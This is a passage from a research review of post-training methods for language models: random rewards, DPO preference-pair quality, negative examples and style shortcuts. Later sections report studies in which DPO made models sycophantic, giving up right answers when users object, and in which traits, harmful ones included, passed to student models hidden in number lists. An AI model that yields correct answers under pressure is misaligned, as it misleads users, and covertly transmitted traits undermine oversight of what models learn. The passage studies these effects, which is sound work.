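In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same questions with similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and by their calculation the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Clipping made the model's answers less varied, but accuracy could improve whether variety fell or rose.

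Clipping can't be necessary for a gain, because Shao and colleagues saw some unclipped runs succeed. In one set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, 5 of 30 runs with random rewards gained more than ten points even though no token reached the clipping limit. Clipping could still make gains more likely in some setups. Runs with random rewards differ so much that comparing a handful with clipping to a handful without may not show whether it does.

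### Test questions the model has already seen

Another explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models only part of each test problem to see whether they could complete it and answer it from memory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of having memorized problems, while a Llama model and an OLMo model did not. Random rewards might therefore help Qwen recall answers it has already seen.

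Results on newer problems fit this idea. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points on a 2024 competition. The 2025 edition was written after the model's training data ended, and on it the flawed rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards did clearly better. Each edition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points.

Yan and colleagues also looked for memorized answers inside the model. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, the correct answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to it, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. In Llama, both became less predictable. They then copied internal activity from the trained Qwen into the original one, one layer at a time. Copying layers 18 to 20 restored much of the trained model's accuracy, but copying layer 21 restored far less.

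They conclude that the middle layers trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that the later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in these layers raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests, which is good evidence that the neurons matter.

It is weaker evidence that the models retrieve answers from memory. The researchers treated every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorized. This group would also include any question the model could now solve because it had switched to writing code. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, a test the researchers consider uncontaminated, and the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards. The researchers suggest that better formatting or existing abilities may explain this smaller gain.

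The direct way to rule out memorized answers is to generate new problems. Mingqi Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems and found that correct rewards led to lasting gains, while random and wrong rewards did not. But Mao and colleagues found that random rewards did improve OLMo models on generated word problems. Contamination may therefore explain part of Qwen's 21-point gain, but it can't explain every gain from random rewards.

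### Whether stronger models have less to lose

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how many of a model's answers are already right. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. Correct rewards would give the right answers a total push of

$$n\Big(1-\frac{n}{G}\Big) = \frac{n(G-n)}{G},$$

before division by the standard deviation. The researchers define the *damage* from random rewards as the part of this push that is lost. In a group of 16, the average damage is 4 when eight answers are right, but only about 0.9 when fifteen are. The variance of the damage shrinks in the same proportion, and there are fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward.

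This fits their observation that accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models. It also fits the results for a Llama model previously trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. With random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much.

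But the average damage exactly equals the total push from correct rewards, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, in strong and weak models alike. Less damage can explain why a model doesn't get worse, but not why it improves. The formula also gives the same damage for four right answers out of sixteen as for twelve, though the coin rewards fewer wrong answers when twelve are right.

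The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, although the researchers present it as evidence that contamination isn't the cause. They themselves report that both the model's original version and its teacher showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao and colleagues tested whether the difference lies in the answers a model writes or in the model that learns from them. They used two published *checkpoints* of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies of the model saved during training. One was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the other 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected data, including math problems.

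Each checkpoint wrote answers to generated word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same coin tosses, and repeated this 16 times for each combination. This experiment used no clipping. The table shows accuracy in percent on 200 new problems.

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Before | Best run | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
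| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | +0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | +2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | +13.7 |

Both checkpoints received rewards for the same wrong answers, so the number of those rewards can't explain why the later one gained more. But the best runs exaggerate the difference. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run gained 66.5 points, but its sixteen runs gained only 4.5 on average, and six ended at 5% or below. Of six statistical comparisons planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later checkpoint changed more, in either direction, when both trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers.

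The grading is also a problem because the models often answered a question and then invented another, and the grader could take a number from the second one. When the researchers graded only the text before the invented question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. The two still responded differently to identical training, which lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 21–29% and raised the later one's to 38–39%. The later checkpoint ended slightly below where the earlier one had started, so random rewards may have partly undone a poor way of answering that the model had picked up in mid-training.

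### Training on meaningless questions

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version kept an instruction to solve the math problem and show the reasoning, while the other consisted entirely of random tokens. They trained a checkpoint from the end of mid-training and tested it on real problems. The checkpoint initially scored about 20.5%. Each row covers 32 runs.

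| Training prompts | Best run (%) | Mean (%) | Runs gaining over 10 points | Runs ending at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems with the instruction | 78.0 | 14.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 68.5 | 17.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 23.0 | 20.4 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction made training change the model more, but didn't make improvement more likely than decline. Accuracy rose or fell by more than ten points in half of the runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, compared with at most 23% without it, but average accuracy fell by three points with the instruction and hardly changed without it.

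A likely reason is that the instruction prompts the model to write something like a solution, so the coin tosses affect how it solves problems. Without the instruction, they affect unrelated text. However, the version without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "solve", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Donovan Clay and colleagues found a similar dependence on prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on math questions. When it trained on ordinary chat prompts, they hardly improved its score on one math test and lowered its score on another.

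Choosing the best run also adds information that the coin doesn't provide, because someone needs correct answers to know which run is best. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among $N$ finished models adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or 5 bits for 32 runs. Here that is enough to separate a model that scores 68.5% from several that score 0%. The mean is therefore a fairer measure of what random rewards do than the best run.

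### Three stages of readiness

The *reachability* of a checkpoint, as Mao and colleagues define it, is the highest average performance that further training can achieve under fixed limits. For a starting checkpoint $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$,

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ ranges over the permitted training methods and $J$ measures performance on the task. If the permitted methods include random rewards, the average gain from them is a lower limit on what further training can add.

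The researchers measured gains on generated word problems at 37 points in the training of OLMo-2-7B, and describe three stages:

| Stage | Example checkpoint | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Receptive | End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | +85.9 | +26.8 |

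The move from the first stage to the second is clear, but you can't always see it in the model's score before training. Two pretraining checkpoints started at 3.5%, but with correct rewards the best run reached 8.5% from one and 55% from the other.

The evidence for the third stage is weaker. Four of the eight runs with random rewards produced most of the gain in the table. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the table's gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than ten points. Fifteen of the 96 mid-training runs ended above 50%, compared with none of the 200 pretraining runs, but all fifteen fell below 50% when the grader required the requested answer format.

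The large gains appeared in a model whose mid-training had already included many similar word problems. This fits the view that training brings out existing abilities, though some of the gains may come from a change in how the model presents its answers.

### An experiment that could decide

Random rewards don't teach a model which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove that this kind of training would be the same with any other answer-checker, because nothing in it depends on the checker. The best-supported explanation is that chance strengthens or weakens habits the model already has, and that some models have a good habit they don't use often enough. Recalling a memorized answer could be one such habit. Clipping may affect which habits get stronger, and a model that is usually right may be less likely to get worse. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed to Qwen's 21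 points.

Researchers could separate these explanations by starting with two versions of a model that differ only in whether their pretraining data contained the test problems. They would first teach both versions the answer format and find a good prompt, so that improvements in either couldn't explain later gains. They would then train each version with random rewards dozens of times, with and without clipping, and compare average scores on the test problems and on newly generated ones.

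If only the copy that had seen the test problems improved, and only on those problems, memorization would be the main cause. A gain that appeared only with clipping would support Shao and colleagues' explanation. If neither copy improved, the original gains probably came from formatting or a poor prompt.

If both copies improved on new problems, the researchers would still need to let the untrained model attempt each problem many times. If it solved most of the newly solved problems in a few of its attempts, random rewards would have made an existing ability more reliable. If it never solved them in thousands of attempts, training would seem to have produced something new, which would be hard to explain on the view that examples only bring out existing abilities.

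## How good the better example must be and how wrong the worse one

A preference pair can show a model which answers are better even when both of its answers are poor, but not if the preferred one is picked at random. Researchers disagree about how good the chosen answer has to be. Some argue that the model learns mostly from the quality gap between the two answers. Others argue that the chosen answer limits what a model can learn and that the rejected one matters little. The disagreement affects how much developers need to spend, because widening the gap with worse answers is cheap, while improving the chosen answers requires stronger models or skilled people.

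### Twenty-one pairs of models

After their first delta learning experiments, Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen answers and the smaller one wrote the rejected answers. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, which gave the gap in average score for each pair. The researchers then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the student in their main experiment, on each pair's answers.

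The student's average on eleven tests rose as the score gap between chosen and rejected answers widened, then leveled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points. The original Tülu 3 preference data followed the same trend. Its chosen answers averaged 4.44, while those from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3.98, but both datasets had gaps above 0.55, which helps explain why they worked about equally well.

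The student improved less than the gap would predict when Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the student, wrote the chosen answers. The benchmark scores from the main experiment show this too. The gap in average score between Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 0.5B (11.5 points) is almost the same as that between Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B (11.7 points). But preferring 1.5B's answers to 0.5B's raised the student's average by 2.1 points, while preferring 3B's to 1.5B's raised it by 6.2.

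Only pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one left the student worse than before. With these pairs, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that both answers were much better than the student's own, so training taught it to avoid good behavior. The large models are probably also close in quality, in which case labels based on size would often be wrong.

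The researchers also compared DPO with SFT on the same chosen answers. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model got stronger. DPO helped with every chosen model when the rejected model was well matched, but the gain hardly grew once the chosen model was as good as the student. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. However, the student had already been through SFT on strong answers, so it may have had little to gain from more SFT.

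### The case for better chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained the same student and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a reward model to score answers from a public dataset, then built six training sets that varied the quality of the chosen answers separately from the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. The table shows the student's results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares its answers to chat prompts with those of a reference model. The student scored 12.7 before training.

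| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 after training |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Improving the chosen answers while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4. Better chosen answers helped less on other tests, adding 1.4 to 3.0 points on general knowledge and 0.7 to 2.8 on school mathematics.

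Pan and colleagues also calculate which model DPO would produce with unlimited data. If the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If $\beta$ is 1 and the student itself writes the rejected answers, then the distribution of rejected answers, $\pi_l$, cancels with the student's starting distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the trained model reproduces the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues take this to suggest that the chosen answers limit how good the trained model can get.

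But they also note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and with such values the formula predicts that a model can go far past its examples. Suppose a student gets half its answers right, all right answers are alike, and all wrong answers are alike. The table shows what the formula predicts for this student.

| Right among chosen answers | Right among rejected answers | Student afterwards, $\beta = 1$ | Student afterwards, $\beta = 0.1$ |
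|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 61% | 99% |
| 80% | 70% | 63% | over 99% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 2% |

In the top row, the student improves even though both sources are worse than it is. Doubling the quality of the chosen answers makes little difference if the gap between chosen and rejected answers stays the same. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the formula helps explain why a model that learned to prefer three headings to two ended up writing 81.

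The best reason for wanting good chosen answers, which the example leaves out, is that they can contain things the student would never write. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO can't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. This can't be exactly true of a real language model, because its answers share parameters and their probabilities add up to 1. For instance, the model that wrote 81 headings had trained on pairs with no more than three. Still, comparing two answers can't teach the student a fact that neither contains.

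### Where the two claims agree

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point. If all the gaps in the experiment by Pan and colleagues were already past that point, that would explain why widening them did little. The studies scored answers on different scales, so the gaps can't be compared directly.

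Both studies also found that weak chosen answers teach less. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of better chosen answers may level off. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the chosen answers' average score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points. In separate runs, chosen answers with an average score of −0.93 gave results of 33.6 to 36.5, at most 3.5 points above the −2.98 result. But those runs used a different mix of answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

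The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. On AlpacaEval 2, Geng and colleagues' student model scored 15.8 when the chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B and 36.1 when they came from Qwen 3B, so the source of the chosen answers mattered a great deal there too. But the original Tülu 3 data, whose chosen answers were better, gave only 32.8.

It remains unclear whether improving the chosen answers still helps once they are better than the student's own. Scoring the student's answers with the reward model that Pan and colleagues used would show whether the weaker chosen answers in their study were worse than the student's. If they were, the two studies would largely agree.

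### Reasoning and search

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested delta learning on a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B, using math problems. The same 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected solutions, while increasingly capable models wrote the chosen ones. Stronger chosen models hardly changed Nemotron's math results but steadily improved its results in science and programming, which the training data didn't cover. The researchers suggest that Nemotron was already too good at math to gain much more. The experiment can't settle the main dispute, because a stronger chosen model both improves the chosen solutions and widens their gap from the rejected ones.

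In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took all the solutions from one model and varied whether the preferred and rejected solutions had correct final answers. The student averaged about 71.1% on math before training. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised this to 73.0%. Training it to prefer one wrong solution to another raised it to 71.9%, and even training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones helped.

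They conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. Supporting this, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest judged differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. But two solutions from the same model that are both right, or both wrong, need not differ consistently in quality, so some of the improvement may come from DPO training itself, regardless of which solution is better.

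How the better and worse examples differ seems to matter, as well as how large the gap between them is. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven pairs of models weaker than Qwen3-8B each raised that model's average, by 0.8 to 4.7 points on reasoning and 0.2 to 3.0 on questions that required search. The search gains varied even though the accuracy gap between chosen and rejected answers was similar in every search pair, at 14 to 16 percentage points.

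The student learned different habits from different pairs of models. Before training, it adapted its searches to earlier findings in 24% of sampled runs and verified information in 57%. Training with a pair of Search-R1 models raised adaptive searching to 89% but lowered verification to 5%, while training with a pair of ordinary Qwen3 models raised verification to 76% but lowered adaptive searching to 15%. Merging the two sets of trained weights produced a model that did each in more than half of its runs.

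Sun and colleagues also tried answers from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, and the student's accuracy on a set of multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch models learn to search using another language model that imitates a search engine. The researchers suspect that the two versions trained with imitations of different difficulty and so learned different habits, rather than the same habits to different degrees. A pair from a similar method, SSRL, also failed. This fits the delta learning theorem, in which comparing two teachers works best when they make the same mistakes.

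### Which wrong answers teach the most

In 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston argued that a learner benefits most from *near misses*, which are examples that almost belong to a concept but don't. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this idea with a method called Likra. They trained one copy of a language model on right answers and another on wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, Likra picks the option with the highest value of

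$$\log p_{\text{right}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}).$$

Suppose a question about compounds has the right answer "table salt" and the wrong answer "salt water". The copy trained on right answers gives "salt water" a log-probability of −1.8 and "table salt" −2.0, so it ranks the wrong answer slightly higher. The copy trained on wrong answers gives them −1.5 and −3.0. Likra subtracts the second copy's log-probabilities from the first's, which gives −0.3 for "salt water" and +1.0 for "table salt", and picks "table salt".

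On school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after SFT on right answers and 81.2% with Likra. Much of the improvement came when the number of wrong examples increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right examples added less than one point on average. So few wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, and Hamdan and Yuret conclude that they brought out knowledge it already had.

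Wrong answers that were near misses worked best. For the question about compounds, "salt water" is a near miss, "reduce the energy requirements" is irrelevant, and "is playing the piano" is unrelated. Even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than SFT alone. The copy trained on right answers hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, while the copy trained on wrong answers learned to separate right answers sharply from plausible wrong ones.

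Likra can choose between given answers but can't easily write its own, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training. The copy trained on wrong answers may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, the other test Hamdan and Yuret used, where accuracy reached 96.3%. Its wrong options are machine-written, so a model might recognize them by their style.

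Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested plausible errors in full math solutions. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write well-formatted, convincing solutions with wrong answers. In one case, a reward model scored such a solution slightly higher than a correct one. They then built DPO pairs with these solutions as the rejected half and the student model's own correct solutions as the chosen half.

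The table shows average scores on seven tests, recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's averages are the sum of the seven divided by eight.

| Student | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO against ordinary wrong solutions | Then DPO against plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

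Plausible errors did best with all three students but added only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which doesn't match the 2.03% average improvement in the paper's abstract. Qwen2.5-7B also did worse on three of the seven tests. The harm from ordinary wrong solutions is clearer, at least for the smallest student.

A near miss is useful as the worse example only if it is wrong. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring the model that wrote the rejected solutions to get the answers wrong, DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on five math tests from 33.3 to 27.0. Qwen2.5-7B had not been through reinforcement learning before DPO.

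### Penalties without rewards

Reinforcement learning can work without good examples. As described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as full GRPO did. It also kept the model's answers more varied. With 256 attempts at each problem from a 2025 competition, the model trained this way solved 53.3% of the problems at least once, compared with 46.7% before training and 43.3% after training that only rewarded right answers.

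These penalties don't immediately ruin a model's writing because they change uncertain choices much more than they change basic grammar. When the model gives probability $p$ to a token in a wrong answer, the penalty lowers that token's logit in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, such as the obvious next word in a phrase, and 0.25 for one with a probability of 0.5.

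This protection doesn't last indefinitely, as Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps. A small reward for right answers, a tenth as strong as the penalty for wrong ones, prevented the decline. They mainly used Qwen models that were already good at reasoning.

Later tests showed that whether penalties alone help depends on the model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that they help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than penalties and rewards together. But penalties alone damaged the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with them and eventually wrote garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties keep moving probability from likely tokens to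 others, until irrelevant ones start to appear. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best balance they tested weighted rewards half as much as penalties.

### When pushing an answer down misfires

Penalizing an answer mostly shifts probability to other answers the model already favors, so it can make another mistake more common. This may explain the poor result when Geng and colleagues paired the 72B model's answers with those of slightly smaller models. As both strong answers became less likely, probability could shift to the student's own weaker ones.

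DPO allows this because its loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. In an example from *Rethinking DPO*, the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1, a ratio of 4. If these drop to, say, 0.2 and 0.001, the ratio rises to 200 and the loss falls, even though answers outside the pair now have nearly 80% of the probability.

A common remedy is to add an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. In Sun and colleagues' early tests on search tasks, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%, and switching to ORPO, a preference method with a built-in SFT term, restored it to 97%. But at common settings, an added SFT term pushes the chosen answer up at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, so the model goes back to imitating the chosen answers, which is harmful if those answers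 are weak.

*Rethinking DPO* proposes limiting the reward for lowering the rejected answer instead. In the loss, it replaces that answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and original ones,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the change in the example would give a mixture of 0.0505 and a ratio of 3.96, slightly below the original 4, so the loss would no longer improve. For a single pair, the chosen answer's probability can't fall below half its original value as long as every training step lowers the loss.

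A model can also learn content from text that training only penalizes. In 2023, Fabien Roger trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, so that it saw certain passwords only in examples that discouraged it from writing them. It still guessed them 13% more often than chance. This is probably because the model has to learn which password belongs in one context to make it less likely there, and can then use that knowledge in another context. The setup was artificial, but the result is a reason to keep secrets and dangerous instructions out of rejected examples.

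## What else a model picks up from the preferred source

A preference pair marks one answer as better but doesn't show why. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the two sets differ in quality, but also in length, layout and many habits that developers never meant to teach. The gains from delta learning show that a student can learn from the difference in quality. Several studies from 2026 examine how much the student also learns from the other differences.

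### A shortcut in fixed pairs

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a feature unrelated to quality, such as bold text, predicts which answer is the chosen one. Suppose the generator of the chosen answers uses bold text with probability $p_c$, the other generator uses it with probability $p_r$, and the two write independently. A guesser picks the answer with bold text, and tosses a coin if both answers or neither have it. The guess is right with probability

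$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r).$$

If the rejected answers use bold text more often, the guesser picks the answer without it, so its accuracy in either case is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$.

If the chosen answer has bold text with probability 0.8 and the rejected one with probability 0.2, only the chosen answer has it in 64% of pairs, only the rejected one has it in 4%, and the other 32% are ties. Picking the answer with bold text and guessing on ties is therefore right 80% of the time. In the main experiment by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o's judgments of quality agreed with the labels 80.5% of the time. A student could thus fit such labels about as well by looking for bold text as by recognizing good answers. A majority vote of three independent features, each right 80% of the time, would be right about 90% of the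 time.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't remove the gap between $p_c$ and $p_r$, because the gap comes from a systematic difference between the models, not from sampling error. The student can also learn shortcuts when the overall gap is zero. If the larger model uses more bold text in math answers and the smaller one uses more in chat, the two differences may cancel in the average, but the student can still learn one shortcut for math and the opposite one for chat.

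In real pairs, the chosen and rejected answers can be very easy to tell apart by formatting alone. The researchers trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to school math problems, excluding length. For one pair of Olmo 2 models, it scored a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time. For a second pair, which they picked to show how bad the problem can get, the figure was 100%.

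They then compared three ways of building preference data from the same prompts. The original dataset has answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge. The fixed pairs each use a larger and a smaller model from one family. The third version draws on nine models and, instead of using a judge, takes the chosen answer from the model with higher test scores. The table shows the average change in points across seven tests.

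| Student | Original data | Fixed pair (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

On average across the four students, the fixed pairs gave about a sixth of the improvement that the original data did. Using nine generators closed a little over a quarter of the gap. Most of that gain came from a test of following precise instructions, and Qwen1.5-4B got worse at school math and programming.

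Length is the most obvious shortcut. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Olmo 2 models wrote the longer answer less than half the time, and all but one of the students also did worse when trained on their pairs than on the original data.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose best small pair matched the original preference data for two students. Most of Curci and colleagues' students were finished chat models, while Geng and colleagues used models that had only been through SFT. That difference may not explain the conflict, because Curci and colleagues also trained an SFT-only model, OLMo2-1B, and the fixed pairs lowered its average by 0.14 points while the original data raised it by 4.80. The training settings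 may matter more, since fixed-pair data worked best with very low learning rates and some early runs didn't try the lowest ones. The evidence linking style to poor results is also indirect, because Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style differences and retrain.

### Sycophancy from harmless-looking answers

A shortcut that changes how a model treats people is more worrying than one that wastes training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model gives up a right answer because the user objects. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models in the study could answer. They then objected in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to demands that the model admit its mistake, and counted how often each model switched to a wrong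 answer.

The rate for OLMo-3-7B rose from about 12% to 32% at the DPO stage and stayed there through reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the DPO data came from the fixed pair mentioned earlier, with Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the rest came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers trained the SFT model again on different parts of the data.

| Further training of the SFT model | Right answers given up (%) |
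|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| DPO on all the data | 31.6 |
| DPO on the fixed pair | 38.1 |
| DPO on the fixed pair, labels swapped | 0.6 |
| DPO on the judged pairs | 21.1 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 |

The paper's main text gives 35% for the fixed pair instead of 38.1%, which doesn't change the pattern. Swapping the labels reversed the effect, so the increase came from the direction of the comparison. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase of DPO on all the data. Six other methods that compare good and bad answers produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

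The student also became much more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B, the model whose answers it learned to prefer. Qwen3-32B gave up only 13.6% of its right answers, and Qwen3-0.6B gave up 0.6%. As in the experiment with headings, the pairs showed the student which way to change but not how far.

To test this more widely, the researchers trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. If $s_C$ is the chosen teacher's rate of sycophancy and $s_R$ the rejected teacher's, the student's rate rose with

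$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}.$$

This log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). That result fits the formula given earlier for DPO with unlimited data, which depends on the ratio of the two teachers' probabilities for an answer and so reflects every difference in how they answer.

The results for individual model pairs are less clear. Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so in most pairs the effects of sycophancy and size can't be separated. They can in two pairs, but the results conflict. In the Olmo 2 family, the smaller model was more sycophantic. Preferring its answers raised the student's sycophancy rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's left it at 11.9%, as the log-ratio predicts. But Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and preferring the 14B model's answers still raised the student's rate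 to 24.5%. Something else about preferring a more capable model seems to contribute to the student's sycophancy.

The training data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in. A judge found that the chosen answers agreed with the user's opinions about as often as the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When just one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

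This made the sycophancy hard to filter out. The researchers used a method that compares a model's internal activity on each pair with the change that training caused. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 examples with this method had reduced another unwanted behavior by 63%, but here deleting 60,000 didn't reduce sycophancy. The sycophancy rate depended on how many fixed-pair examples the student saw, regardless of which ones. It was 14.3% after 10,000 random pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, rather than a small set causing most of the sycophancy.

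When the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the student with swapped labels still gave in 82% of the time. Swapping the labels also taught the student to prefer a much weaker model's answers.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Research on *subliminal learning* offers a partial explanation of how a student can learn to give in to users from answers that don't show it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. This student became more likely to name owls when asked for its favorite animal. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or written reasoning, and with harmful traits, including the broad misalignment described earlier.

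*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the model's internal activity. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts that activity in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the model talk about cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same model can reproduce the altered numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

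The explanation also accounts for two of the conditions for subliminal learning. The teacher and student usually have to share a base model, because the shift toward cats has different side effects on numbers in another model. The model also needs a direction for the trait that is strong enough to change its behavior. Qwen2.5-7B had no such direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't pick up a preference for any of them.

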